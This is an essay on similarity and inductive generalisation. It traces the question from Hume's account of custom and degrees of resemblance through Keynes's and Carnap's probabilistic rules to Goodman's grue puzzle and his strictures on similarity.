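# Similarity and generalisation: from Hume's account of induction to Shepard's law and machine learning

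## What did Hume say about similarity and learning from experience?

Someone who has eaten bread for years and found it nourishing will eat a loaf from an unfamiliar bakery because she takes it to be like the others and expects it to nourish her too. Philosophers call this kind of inference from observed cases to unobserved ones *induction*. Its conclusion could be false even though the observations are true, since the new loaf might be mouldy inside. *Generalisation*, a slightly wider term common in psychology and computer science, means extending a response, label or property learned for some items to new ones, whether or not anyone explicitly draws a conclusion. In both cases the learner needs some way to pick out the new items that her experience bears on, and the usual answer has been that it bears on the similar ones.

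The Scottish philosopher David Hume (1711–1776) gave that answer its classic statement and also identified the problem with it. He discussed the subject first in the long *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739) and again in the shorter *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Most people know the argument from the *Enquiry*. The *Treatise* has more psychology, including a passage about degrees of resemblance that gets much less attention.

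### The argument of the Enquiry

Hume begins *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, the fourth section of the *Enquiry*, by dividing the objects of human inquiry into "relations of ideas" and "matters of fact". Thought alone can establish relations of ideas, such as the truths of geometry and arithmetic. This is not so for matters of fact, because we can conceive their opposites without contradiction. For example, the claim that the sun will not rise tomorrow is presumably false, but it is intelligible. Hume then asks how people come to believe matters of fact that they are neither perceiving nor remembering.

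His first answer is that they reason from causes and effects. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has had a letter from him, and a traveller who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there. But nobody can discover an object's causes or effects just by inspecting it. Adam, with perfect reason and no experience, could not have told from the fluidity and transparency of water that it would suffocate him. Hume thinks that habit hides this ignorance in familiar cases, so that we imagine we would have known at first sight that one billiard ball would set another moving. Before any experience, it is just as conceivable that both balls would stop dead, or that the first would bounce straight back.

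For Hume, knowledge of causes comes from experience, and learning from experience depends on similarity. We can perceive the colour, weight and consistency of bread, but not whatever in it nourishes the human body, which Hume calls its "secret powers". We know from past meals that particular loaves nourished the people who ate them at particular times. To expect the same of the next loaf, we must also suppose that things alike in appearance have similar hidden powers. Hume writes, "From causes, which appear similar, we expect similar effects", and he takes this to sum up all our conclusions from experience. In *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, Millican calls the supposition that the unobserved will resemble the observed the Uniformity Principle.

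What supports the principle? Hume works through the possibilities.

Hume argued that the step from "past loaves nourished us" to "similar loaves will nourish us" is not self-evident. They are different propositions, and we cannot see that the second is true just by considering the first.

Hume argued that no one can demonstrate that the course of nature will not change. A demonstration is a proof whose denial would be a contradiction, and whatever people can distinctly conceive involves no contradiction. They can conceive of trees that flourish in December and decay in June, or of something that falls from the clouds and resembles snow in every other way, yet tastes of salt or burns like fire.

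The remaining option is to argue from experience that the principle will keep holding because it has held so far. But every argument from experience already assumes that the unobserved will resemble the observed, so this argument is circular. A long record of regularity does not help, because the question is what such a record justifies anyone in expecting. Hume adds that a thing's hidden nature sometimes changes while its appearance stays the same, and he asks what rules out this happening everywhere.

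It would be easy to come away thinking that, for Hume, looking alike is all there is to it. He uses eggs to show otherwise. "Nothing so like as eggs", he says, and yet nobody expects every egg to taste the same on account of that likeness. Firm expectation comes only after a long run of uniform trials. The point does double duty for him. It shows that apparent similarity does not produce an expectation by itself, and it counts against the idea that reason produces it at all, because a chain of reasoning from likeness ought to work as well on one instance as on a hundred that differ from it in nothing. Two ingredients are needed, then: the new case has to resemble the old ones, and the old ones have to show a constant connection between the look and the effect. With eggs the resemblance is nearly perfect and the constant connection is what fails. (Hume doesn't spell out why, but anyone who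 has eaten many eggs has probably met a bad one.)

### Custom

In the next section, *Sceptical Solution of these Doubts*, Hume says that custom, or habit, rather than argument, leads people from past loaves to a conclusion about the next one. Repetition leaves a tendency to go on in the same way, without any reasoning. Someone who has often met flame and heat together expects heat on seeing flame, and can no more prevent this than she can help loving a person who does her good. Custom also explains why people can learn from many similar cases what they can't learn from one, which reason could not explain. A geometer who has reasoned about one circle learns nothing more by surveying all the others, but a habit grows with each repetition. Hume uses the word "custom" only to name a tendency that everyone recognises, and he is content to leave its cause unexplained.

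An obvious objection to Hume's account is that people often learn from a single trial. In a note to "Of the Reason of Animals", a section of the *Enquiry*, he replies that anyone who has lived for a while among nature's regularities acquires a general habit of expecting the unknown to resemble the known, and that this habit lets one careful experiment do the work of many. The reply is plausible for adults. It is less convincing for his own example of a child who touches a candle flame once and afterwards avoids every candle, since an infant has had little time to form such a habit. The reply also lets custom explain both gradual and immediate learning, and Hume offers little to predict which will happen, beyond requiring that a single experiment be accurate and free of irrelevant circumstances.

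### Weaker resemblance, weaker inference

In *Of the probability of causes*, a chapter of the *Treatise*, Hume treats resemblance as a matter of degree. He lists reasons why a belief about an unobserved matter of fact may fall short of full assurance. We may have seen too few cases to form a habit, or our experience may be mixed. If nineteen ships in twenty come home, a person watching one leave port expects it to return, but with some doubt. The third reason, which he calls analogy, is that the new case only partly resembles the old ones. This weakens the belief even when past experience is long and uniform.

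Hume held that belief in an effect depends on the constant conjunction of two kinds of object in past experience and on the resemblance of the present object to one of those kinds. He took a belief to be an especially lively idea, which gets its liveliness from what the person is now perceiving. Habit carries the liveliness from the flame she sees to the heat she expects, and it carries less if the present object doesn't quite match the ones that formed the habit. Because resemblance has many degrees, the reasoning becomes "proportionably more or less firm and certain". Even a reader who finds this account of ideas quaint can take the claim about degrees seriously.

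In the next chapter Hume gives more everyday examples. A man used to eating pears and peaches will accept melons when he can't get his favourite fruit, and a drunkard who acquired the taste on red wine will drink white almost as eagerly. Hume writes that "in proportion as the resemblance decays, the probability diminishes", but the probability keeps some force as long as any trace of resemblance remains.

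On this account, the tendency to generalise is strongest for the learned case, weakens as new items differ more from it, and disappears only when no resemblance is left. Experimenters first measured this kind of decline about two centuries later, and the psychologist Roger Shepard eventually proposed a law giving the curve a definite mathematical form. Hume claimed only that we are less confident when things are less alike. His phrase "in proportion" suggests a straight line, but he had no scale for resemblance, and without one there is no fact about whether the line is straight or curved.

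Hume kept the idea in the *Enquiry*, which he asked readers in 1775 to take in place of the *Treatise* as the statement of his views. He opens the ninth section with it. Where cases are entirely similar, as with one piece of iron and another, nobody doubts that the next piece will have weight. Where they are less similar, the inference keeps some force "in proportion to the degree of similarity and resemblance". For example, an anatomist who has shown that blood circulates in a frog or a fish has a strong presumption that it circulates in all animals. In the *Dialogues concerning Natural Religion*, the sceptic Philo uses the same principle against an opponent's attempt to rest religion on arguments from experience. He argues that each departure from similarity takes away a proportionate amount of evidence, until only a very weak analogy remains.

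Hume also noticed that resemblance can mislead. He imagines a man hanging from a high tower in an iron cage, who knows that the iron will hold but trembles anyway, because the depth below him resembles situations in which people fall. The resemblance lies in what Hume calls "superfluous" circumstances, which often accompany a cause without being part of it. He traces prejudice to the same source, giving the example of people who believe that Irishmen have no wit and keep believing it while a witty Irishman is talking to them. His remedy is a further kind of generalising, in which people learn from experience rules for telling causes from the circumstances that accompany them. One such rule is that a circumstance is no part of the cause if the effect can occur without it. A reflective person uses these rules to correct the first impression.

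Hume therefore did not think all habits equally good. He says that philosophers accept analogy as a reasonable foundation for belief and reject prejudice, though custom produces both. His rules help separate relevant likenesses from irrelevant ones once there is enough varied experience to apply them to. In the twentieth century, Nelson Goodman showed that resemblance alone is a poor guide to which likenesses are relevant.

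### Animals

If people learn from experience through custom rather than reasoning, then creatures that cannot reason should learn in much the same way. Hume thought they plainly did. A horse used to the field knows how high it can leap and won't try a higher fence. An old greyhound leaves the tiring part of the chase to the younger dogs and places itself where the hare will double back. A dog cowers at a raised whip and answers to its name, an arbitrary sound it must have learned.

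Hume argues from these cases that animals infer more than they perceive, and that they do so because the present object is like past ones. They cannot be relying on a proof that nature is uniform, since even philosophers have trouble finding one, so custom must be what moves them. He then reasons, explicitly by analogy, that custom very probably also moves children, ordinary people, and philosophers when they are not philosophising. In the corresponding chapter of the *Treatise*, *Of the reason of animals*, he goes further and makes animals a "touchstone" for theories of the mind. Any account of a mental operation that people share with animals must fit both, so an account too subtle for a dog is false of people as well. He also describes what amounts to an experiment, in which a dog is beaten after one signal for a while and then after a different one, and its expectations shift with its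 most recent experience.

The weak point in Hume's argument is the assumption that a creature that cannot state an argument cannot be doing anything equivalent to one. Its nervous system might carry out an elaborate calculation without the creature knowing. Hume's conclusion leaves room for this. He says learning from experience is "nothing but a species of instinct or mechanical power" that works in us without our knowing, and compares it to the instinct that teaches a bird to sit on its eggs. He explains why people do so much better than dogs, and some people better than others, by differences in factors such as memory, attention, how long a chain of consequences a person can follow, and what books and conversation add to their own experience.

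### Two questions

Custom explains how people and animals generalise, but not why they should. Hume draws this distinction in reply to an imagined critic who says that his behaviour refutes his doubts, since he eats his bread like everyone else. "As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point", he replies, but as a philosopher he still wants to know the foundation of the inference. Even a complete psychology of learning would leave open what, if anything, justifies generalising. Hume does remark, in Sceptical Solution, that custom keeps our thoughts in line with the course of nature and that our species could not survive without it. But this shows only that custom has, fortunately, worked so far, and using it as a reason to expect custom to keep working would be circular in the same way as before.

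Scholars disagree about which of the two questions Hume's argument addresses. They agree that his stated conclusion is that induction is not "founded on" reason, but they disagree about what he meant by "reason". Millican reports that Don Garrett, Harold Noonan and David Owen take it to mean the activity of reasoning, so that Hume's conclusion is about mechanism and says that reasoning does not cause inductive beliefs. Others think Hume was attacking an inflated conception of reason and had no real doubts about induction. Millican thinks the doubts are genuine. On his reading, Hume's target is John Locke, who held that reason perceives probable connections between evidence and conclusion much as the eye perceives objects. Hume's argument rules out any such perception, leaving custom and a more modest science that looks for order in experience without claiming insight into why it holds.

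Hume's text offers some support for both readings. The child and the candle fit the reading about mechanism, because an argument too difficult for an infant to follow cannot be what moves the infant, though it might still be a good argument. The charge of circularity fits a discussion of justification better, since circular arguments can persuade people. A defender of the mechanism reading can correctly reply that nobody could acquire the Uniformity Principle from an argument that needs it as a premise, so I doubt that the circularity alone decides the matter.

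Millican also points to a gap that remains however Hume's argument is read. Hume never considers whether mathematical reasoning about probability, starting from principles that don't depend on experience, could give induction a rational foundation. Millican calls that possibility highly questionable, but Hume does not rule it out.

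## Can the strength of an inference from similarity be calculated?

Hume gave no way to calculate how strong an inference from similar cases is, or how much it weakens as the resemblance decreases. In the twentieth century several philosophers tried to do so using probability theory. If the support that past loaves of bread give to a prediction about the next one is a probability, there might be a formula for how it changes with the number of loaves and their similarity to the new one.

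### Keynes and the varied eggs

John Maynard Keynes discussed Hume's example of the eggs in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He agreed with Hume that a hundred identical eggs support a conclusion no better than one does, but thought this was because Hume had described a poor experiment. Hume should have tried eggs from the town and the country, in January and in June. He might then have discovered that eggs can be good or bad however alike they look.

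Keynes calls the properties that all the examined cases share their *positive analogy*, and the properties that only some of them have their *negative analogy*. There are also likenesses and differences that nobody has checked. Someone who concludes that all eggs taste good assumes that being an egg is enough to make something taste good. If every egg she has tasted also came from one farm in June, perhaps the farm or the month is responsible, and an egg from another farm in another month helps to rule that out. Keynes thought that new cases are valuable only because they reduce the likenesses that the conclusion ignores, so a single very different egg can support the conclusion more than fifty from the same basket. Repetition still helps someone who knows little about her eggs, since a new one may differ from the rest in ways she hasn't noticed.

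He supports this with a short derivation. Let p be the probability of a general claim before any cases come in, and let q be the probability that the observed cases would all have turned out as they did even if the claim were false. If the claim implies each observed result, its probability afterwards is

p / (p + q(1 − p)).

A new case can raise the claim's probability only by lowering q, the probability of the observed results if the claim is false. It can't lower q if the earlier results already made its own result certain. Suppose p, the claim's initial probability, is 0.1, and someone tastes five varied eggs that all taste good. If each egg independently had an even chance of tasting good were the claim false, q is 1/32 and the claim's probability rises to about 0.78. If the other four eggs are exact duplicates of the first, q stays at 1/2 and the probability rises to only about 0.18.

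The formula is useless if the starting probability p is zero, because then no number of eggs can raise it. Keynes thought that people get their starting probability from analogy, and that this is reasonable only if the countless properties of an object arise from a limited number of underlying "generator" properties. Observable properties would then come in a limited number of groups, and any two that occur together would have some chance of belonging to the same group. But if two different generators can make an egg look fresh and only one of them makes it taste good, the look does not guarantee the taste. Keynes saw this, and so he also had to assume some chance that each property has only one source. These are assumptions about the world, and someone who doubts, with Hume, that nature is uniform can doubt them too.

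Keynes did not expect that the strength of an inference from similarity could usually be calculated. He thought that many probabilities have no exact numerical value, and that we can rank two general claims by their initial probability only in special cases, such as when one claim is a more cautious version of the other. He also insisted that the strength of an argument does not depend on whether its conclusion turns out to be true. The numbers 5, 15, 35, 45, 65 and 95 all end in five and are all divisible by five. The numbers 7, 17, 37, 47, 67 and 97 all end in seven and are all prime. We could infer from these examples that every number ending in five is divisible by five, which is true, and that every number ending in seven is prime, which is false because 27 is not. Keynes says the two arguments are equally strong if the evidence is equally good in other respects.

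### Carnap's rule

Rudolf Carnap, a leading logical empiricist, wanted to express the strength of inductive inferences in numbers. He worked on what he called inductive logic from 1942 until his death in 1970, and treated the degree to which evidence confirms a hypothesis as a logical relation between the two, given a particular language for describing the world.

Carnap's starting point can be shown with four beads, each either scarlet or not, which gives sixteen possible arrangements. If we give each arrangement the same probability, we learn nothing from experience, because after three scarlet beads the chance that the fourth is scarlet is still one half. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), Carnap proposed giving equal probability to the five possible totals of scarlet beads, from none to four, and dividing each total's probability equally among its arrangements. The only arrangement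 with four scarlet beads therefore gets 1/5, while the four arrangements with three get 1/20 each. After three scarlet beads, the fourth is four times as likely to be scarlet as not.

This method favours uniform arrangements. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, Carnap presented it as a logical replacement for the traditional metaphysical principle that nature is uniform. But both ways of sharing out the probability obey the axioms of probability, and both treat the beads alike. The expectation that the next bead will be like the last ones comes from choosing the second way, so a sceptic can ask Carnap to justify that choice.

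In 1952 Carnap widened his proposal into a family of rules. Suppose that things come in k types and that we have observed n of them, of which n_j belonged to type j. The probability that the next one is of type j is

(n_j + λ/k) / (n + λ).

The number λ (lambda) sets how much weight we give to the starting assumption that all types are equally probable. If λ is 0, the prediction equals the observed proportion, n_j/n. As λ grows, the prediction moves towards 1/k and responds more slowly to evidence. In effect, we begin as if we had already seen λ items, spread evenly over the types. Carnap did not think that logic fixes λ. He compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which its owner may exchange for a better one, though he later preferred to choose methods on grounds of principle.

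Suppose a bag contains beads of four colours (scarlet, crimson, green and blue), so k is 4, and let λ also be 4. If we draw ten beads and all are scarlet, the probability that the next is scarlet is (10 + 1)/(10 + 4), or 11/14. The other three colours get 1/14 each. Crimson is much more like scarlet than blue is, but the rule gives crimson and blue the same probability, and would do so however closely crimson resembled scarlet.

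This insensitivity to similarity comes from an assumption that Carnap shared with the Cambridge logician W. E. Johnson. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, calls it Johnson's sufficientness postulate. Under this assumption, the probability that the next observation will be of a given type depends only on how often that type has turned up and on the total number of observations, so it makes no difference whether the other observations were of similar types.

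Carnap's early system allows a limited kind of analogy when we describe things by several properties. Suppose we have examined one berry, which was red, round and sweet, and we apply his 1950 method to the eight possible combinations of red or not, round or not, and sweet or not. If we know only that a new berry is red, the probability that it is sweet rises from 1/2 to 3/5. If we also learn that it is not round, the probability falls back to 1/2. The known difference in shape cancels the effect of the shared colour, whereas Hume, and probably most people, would still give the shared colour some weight.

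### Attribute spaces

Carnap addressed this problem in *A Basic System of Inductive Logic*, published in two parts in 1971 and 1980, after his death. He now supposed that types, like colours, belong to a space in which some lie closer together than others. This space provides two further sets of numbers. One measures the width of each type, so that a colour covering twice as much of the space as another can start with twice the probability. The other measures how similar each pair of types is, so that observing one type can raise the probability of similar types. With the right settings, observing ten scarlet beads can make crimson more probable than blue.

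Carnap suggested a weaker form of the sufficientness postulate that would allow for similarity, but he did not find the family of rules that follows from it. Di Maio derived that family in *Predictive Probability and Analogy by Similarity in Inductive Logic* (1995).

### Analogies that fade and analogies that last

Other philosophers looked for simpler ways to get the same effect. As Huttegger explains, Brian Skyrms proposed mixing several Carnapian rules in 1993. His example was a wheel of fortune on which a result should also raise the probability of the positions next to it. To apply this to the beads, suppose one rule starts with weights of 3 each for scarlet and crimson and 1 each for green and blue, and a second rule has the reverse. Before any draws, we think each rule is equally likely to be right. Ten scarlet beads are 66 times as probable under the rule that favours reds, so after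 drawing them we rely almost entirely on that rule. The next bead is then scarlet with probability 0.72, crimson with probability 0.17, and green or blue with probability 0.06 each. Crimson is now nearly three times as probable as blue, though neither has been drawn.

In this method, likeness between types can shape our early expectations, but observed frequencies eventually outweigh it. After a thousand scarlet beads, crimson has a probability of only about 0.003. Likeness loses its influence because Skyrms kept Carnap's condition of *exchangeability*, that the order in which observations arrive makes no difference to their joint probability.

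Several other writers, among them Ilkka Niiniluoto and Theo Kuipers, dropped exchangeability and put the counts of similar types directly into the formula, so that the analogy lasts. Huttegger finds these systems a little ad hoc, because it is unclear what someone would have to believe about the world for them to be the right ones to use. His own rule also has a lasting analogy, but he derives it from explicit postulates. Suppose doctors give a drug to men and women and record whether each patient recovers, stays the same or gets worse. The probability that the next woman recovers is

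(w + βm + a) / (W + βM + A),

where w of the W women treated so far have recovered, m of the M men have recovered, a is the starting weight for recovery, and A is the sum of the starting weights for all three outcomes. The number β (beta) sets how much a man's result counts towards a prediction about a woman. If β is 0 the men's results are irrelevant, and if β is 1 they count as much as the women's own.

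Suppose each starting weight is 1, and ten men have taken the drug and recovered but no woman has taken it yet. The first woman's chance of recovery is 1/3 if β is 0 and 6/8 if β is 1/2. This increase seems a sensible use of evidence from a similar group.

The rule looks worse after a long trial. If 600 out of 1,000 women and 900 out of 1,000 men have recovered, then with β still at 1/2 it gives the next woman a 70 per cent chance, and more patients recovering at the same rates will never bring that down to 60. Critics of lasting analogy objected that predictions ought to converge on the observed frequencies, a requirement known as Reichenbach's axiom. Huttegger replies that this is the wrong requirement when the types depend on each other throughout, for example because both groups respond to the same changes in their environment. Such cases may exist, but his rule uses only the total counts,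 so for the same totals it would make the same prediction whether a change that affected both groups was recent or old. For an ordinary drug trial of this length, the women's own record looks like the better guide.

Greater similarity between two systems may not always mean more support for an inference from one to the other. In *The Formal Structure(s) of Analogical Inference*, Gebharter and Osimani (2025) studied a probabilistic model in which evidence about one system bears on a hypothesis about another. In some circumstances, raising the believed degree of similarity between the systems made the evidence confirm the hypothesis less. They also built a second model in which support always rises and falls with similarity, and concluded that the two models capture different types of analogical inference.

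### Where do the distances come from?

In all of these methods, someone has to supply the similarities. In the bead example, the weights 3, 3, 1 and 1 group scarlet with crimson. The arithmetic works just as well if they group scarlet with blue, which gives blue 0.17 and crimson 0.06 after the same ten draws. The person using Huttegger's rule likewise chooses β by her own judgement. His postulates guarantee that her predictions are consistent with what she already believes about how alike men and women are, but not that those beliefs are right. Keynes had a similar difficulty, since he relied on direct judgements that some properties, such as mere position in time and space, are irrelevant.

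Carnap made degrees of confirmation relative to a language, and treated the choice of a suitable language as a separate question about applying inductive logic. The attribute space comes with the language, so choosing the distances within it is part of that question.

Distances can be measured from people's judgements of similarity. In *Similarity-based reasoning in conceptual spaces* (2023), students arranged the names of twenty mammals on a screen, placing similar animals close together. Each student then rated arguments such as "cats have property M4, so zebras have property M4" on a scale from 0 to 100. Among the 58 students kept in the analysis, the distances on a student's own screen predicted that student's ratings well. For the average student, the fitted curve gives a rating of about 61 when two animals are a tenth of the screen's width apart, and about 21 when they are half a width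 apart.

Carnap's idea describes fairly well how people reason, once somebody has measured the distances. But these distances record what the students think is similar, and the properties were invented labels, so no student could be right or wrong about whether zebras have M4. Douven, Verheyen and colleagues (2025), in *Analogical reasoning*, note that Carnap had asked whether people ought to reason this way, and that the question had gone unanswered. They address it using a more developed theory of such spaces. Any answer must depend on whether things close together in the space also tend to share the property in question, which is a fact about the world that the formulas do not establish.

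## Why is resemblance alone not enough to justify a prediction?

Hume doubted that anyone could show that the future will resemble the past. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) thought this was the wrong worry, because the future will resemble the past in some way whatever happens. Knowing this doesn't help anyone decide what to expect. Goodman made the point with an invented colour word, which he discussed at length in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), and returned to the point in a later essay about similarity in general.

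### Grue

Only some general claims gain support from their instances. Finding that one piece of copper conducts electricity is evidence that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son is no evidence that every man in the room is. Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if observed cases support extending it to new cases, and he wanted to know what distinguishes these predicates from others.

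Goodman's test case was the word "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) defines as follows. Let t be some future time, say the first moment of 2050. A thing is *grue* if someone examines it before t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. A green emerald that a jeweller looked at last year is grue, and so is a blue sapphire that will stay buried until 2060. A stone doesn't have to change colour at t to be grue, since the definition only sorts things by their colour and whether anyone examines them before t.

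Suppose gemmologists have examined a thousand emeralds and found them all green. Because they did this before 2050, all thousand are also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" each have a thousand positive instances and no exceptions. But the first claim implies that an emerald first examined in 2051 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. We could just as easily invent a word that would lead us to predict red emeralds, or striped ones.

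Carnap's formulas have the same problem. Suppose we have seen ten emeralds, all green, and we apply his 1952 rule with k and λ both set to 2. If we sort emeralds into green and not green, the probability that the next one is green is 11/12. If we sort them into grue and not grue, the probability that the next one is grue is also 11/12. But if nobody examines the next emerald before 2050, it can't be both green and grue, yet the two probabilities add up to more than 1. The rule gives an answer only after someone chooses the vocabulary, and the answer depends on that choice.

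The form of their definitions gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue". Carnap proposed to allow only purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions mention no particular time or place. This would exclude "grue", because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied by defining a second word, *bleen*, which applies to things that are examined before t and blue, or not examined before t and green. People who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would have to define "green" as covering things examined before t that are grue, and things not examined before t that are bleen. The two sets of definitions mirror each other exactly, so for these speakers "green" is the word whose definition mentions a date.

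The symmetry between "green" and "grue" weakens once we look beyond colour words. Green light has a certain range of wavelengths, and emeralds reflect it because of the traces of metal in them. To keep the symmetry, the grue-speakers would have to rewrite their optics and chemistry in grue-like terms. It would then be hard to say whether they expected something different from us or only described the same expectation in other words. This seems a good reason to think that "green" and "grue" are not equally suited to prediction. But it relies on a great deal of science that people also learned by induction, and resemblance among the emeralds plays no part in it.

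### Entrenchment

Goodman answered that "green" is better *entrenched* than "grue", because people have used "green" in a great many past predictions and "grue" in hardly any. When two conflicting hypotheses fit past observations equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other. A hypothesis is projectible if it has some positive instances, no counterexamples and some cases still to examine, and if every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. If neither of two conflicting hypotheses overrides the other, neither is projectible. A new word, such as a newly coined scientific term, can inherit entrenchment from an older word it derives from.

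This is close to Hume's idea of custom, but the habit now concerns the words we use. Goodman thought that induction had no deeper justification, and he pointed out that deductive logic has none either. We accept rules of logic because they agree with the inferences we judge to be valid, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to give up. We adjust the rules and our judgments until they agree. Goodman thought we could ask for nothing more in the case of induction.

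Goodman's account plausibly describes how people choose their predicates, but it does not explain why the choice should work. How often people have used a word makes no difference to the colour of stones still in the ground. Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, objects that Goodman's account makes whether an induction is proper depend on the language in which someone states it. A community that had always spoken of grue would be as entitled to expect blue emeralds in 2051 as we are to expect green ones, and at least one of the two predictions would be wrong.

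Contact with the world up to 2050 can't favour "green" over "grue", because every prediction about emeralds that speakers of either language had made and checked by then would have succeeded. So Goodman couldn't justify our preference for "green" by saying that languages develop through contact with the world and tend to lose bad predicates.

### Any next point lies on some curve

Goodman widened the argument in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970). His fifth stricture is that similarity does not justify predictions. He asks us to imagine plotting two measured quantities, such as the pressure and volume of some material, and finding that all the points so far lie on a straight line. A next point on the same line would resemble the earlier ones in that respect. But a point well off the line would also resemble them, because some curve passes through it and all the earlier points.

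It is easy to check this with three points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). The straight line y = x passes through them all and predicts that y will be 4 when x is 4. Now consider

y = x + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

The added term is zero at x = 1, 2 and 3 for every value of c, so this curve also passes through all three points. At x = 4 the prediction is 4 + 6c, which is 10 if c is 1 and −2 if c is −1. With the right c, the prediction can be any number.

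The Uniformity Principle in Hume's argument is true but useless unless we know which resemblance to follow. Goodman suspected that we usually get the order of explanation wrong. We think of the point on the straight line as the similar one because we already habitually predict by straight lines, so our inductive practice may set the standard of similarity instead of depending on it.

### Counting shared properties

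Goodman's seventh stricture on similarity is that we cannot measure how alike two things are by the properties they have in common. If sharing one property were enough to make two things similar, everything would be similar to everything. If they had to share all their properties, no two things would be similar. He also argued that counting shared properties doesn't help, because any two things have as many in common as any other two.

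Suppose a universe contains only a loaf, a roll, a brick and a shoe, and that belonging to any class of these things counts as a property. Four things form 16 classes, including the empty one. The loaf and the roll belong together to four of these: the pair by itself, the pair with the brick, the pair with the shoe, and all four things. The loaf and the brick also belong together to four, as does every other pair. In a universe of n things, a class that contains a given pair may include or leave out each of the other n − 2, so every pair shares 2^(n−2) classes, a quarter of the total.

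The argument assumes that every class, however miscellaneous, corresponds to a property. One could object that "being the loaf or the brick" is not a real property, but Satosi Watanabe, who worked on pattern recognition, reached the same result by combining ordinary features with "and", "or" and "not". He called it the theorem of the ugly duckling, after the Hans Christian Andersen story, because it implies that a swan and an ugly duckling are as similar as two swans. Blumson examines the theorem in detail in *Does everything resemble everything else to the same degree?* and calls its consequence "barely believable".

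Suppose we describe birds by two features, white and large. This gives four kinds of bird. Each predicate we can build from the two features picks out a set of these kinds, so there are again 16 predicates. Any two different kinds share exactly four of them, so counting every predicate makes all pairs equally similar. We can avoid this by counting only the simple features, but which features are simple depends on where we start. We could call a bird *even* if it is both white and large, or neither. Someone who learned "white" and "even" first could then correctly define a large bird as one that is both white and even, or neither, which makes "large" the compound. The table below shows how many features a large white bird shares with each of the other kinds under the three ways of counting.

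| Compared with | Counting "white" and "large" | Counting "white" and "even" | Counting all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| small white bird | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| large grey bird | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| small grey bird | 0 | 1 | 4 |

This is the same trick as grue. If we consider only things that are green or blue, a thing is grue when it is both green and examined before t, or neither. Watanabe (1986), in *Epistemological Relativity*, treated Goodman's emerald and his own duckling as examples of a single kind of relativity arising from logic and language, and proved a general theorem that covers both. (The no-free-lunch theorems in the theory of machine learning have a related moral.)

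### Respects and weights

Since it is absurd that a raven resembles a writing desk as much as it resembles a magpie, at least one premise of the argument must be false. Some philosophers have tried to shorten the list of properties. David Armstrong, for example, admitted conjunctive properties but no negative or disjunctive ones. Blumson argues that on Armstrong's view each thing would have at most one property, so no two different things would resemble each other. Blumson prefers to keep all the properties and weight each by how natural or important it is.

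Goodman had considered weighting properties and found the weights too unstable. In his example of luggage at an airport, an onlooker may notice the colour and shape of the cases, while the pilot cares about weight and the owner about destination. Suppose there is a black case of 20 kilos bound for Oslo, a black case of 8 kilos bound for Rome, and a red case of 20 kilos bound for Rome. The onlooker will pair the two black cases, the pilot the two heavy ones, and someone loading the planes the two going to Rome. In another example, two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds something bright red. The first two look most alike, but the second contains hydrochloric acid and the other two contain water, one of them dyed, so a thirsty person would group the first and third.

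These examples show that similarity depends on who is comparing and why, not that the notion is hopelessly vague. Once we know the purpose, each of the three people at the airport has a definite answer. A theory of similarity can therefore include the context as one of its terms. Amos Tversky's psychological model compares things by their shared and distinctive features, and lets the weight of each feature vary with the context. Peter Gärdenfors, a Swedish cognitive scientist, gave up on defining similarity by the number of shared properties and used geometry instead. In his theory of *conceptual spaces*, things have positions in several spaces, such as one for colour and one for taste, and similarity is nearness within whichever spaces matter at the time. The context can also stretch a dimension so that differences along it count for more.

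Goodman also objected that once we name the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" is superfluous. To say that two cases are similar in being black is only to say that both are black. He is right about that sentence, but not about similarity in general. We can say that pink is closer to red than green is without finding a colour that pink and red share. When several respects matter at once, "more similar overall" also expresses a balance among them that no single shared property captures. In Gärdenfors's theory, similarity helps to determine what the properties are. If every colour word has a best example, and each shade takes the word whose best example is nearest, the distances between shades determine the boundaries of red and orange.

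Goodman also doubted measured distances between sensory qualities. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave above, but a musician may well judge the two Cs more alike. Goodman accepted that laboratory comparisons can produce tidy maps of such qualities, but thought the comparisons create a measure of similarity rather than record an existing one. In the study of mammals described earlier, though, the students' maps also predicted their ratings of arguments. One would not expect this if the maps merely reflected the task of placing names on a screen.

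### What fixes the respects?

If similarity is definite only once someone has chosen the respects and their weights, anyone who explains something by similarity must also explain where these come from. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) accepts this and argues that psychology can supply much of the answer, because people's standards of similarity change in regular ways. People judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more alike when asked about them as pets than when given no context. Beginners in physics grouped problems by their surface features, while experts grouped them by the principles needed to solve them. Young children who were shown an object were more inclined to match it by shape when the experimenter called it a "wug" and asked for another wug than when asked to "find another one". Medin and colleagues also think that comparing two things partly determines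 the respects. Told that an atom is like the solar system, we look for relations they share, such as one thing revolving around another, and ignore the sun's being hot and yellow.

Medin and colleagues make a good case that psychologists can study similarity meaningfully. They also worry, on Goodman's behalf, that experimenters and their subjects may share the same unspoken sense of what matters, which would make similarity look more stable in the laboratory than it is. Some of their evidence fits Goodman's suggestion that induction sets the standard of similarity. At first, infants of ten to twelve months who had seen various cups generalised by overall likeness. After some experience of how the bottom of a cup holds things in, they learned to rely on that feature instead.

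Even a complete psychology of this kind would show only which resemblances people follow. A prediction is justified only if those resemblances are the ones that matter in the world. W. V. Quine thought that natural selection had partly ensured this. Hatef puts more trust in science. He distinguishes intuitive from theoretical similarity, and holds that the projectible predicates are those that track theoretical similarity. Intuitive similarity differs from ordinary measures of distance, which are the same in both directions, because we more readily say that an ellipse is like a circle than that a circle is like an ellipse. Scientists have gradually moved away from intuitive similarity. For example, colour played a large part in early classifications of the elements, but chemists now arrange them by atomic number, which is not visible.

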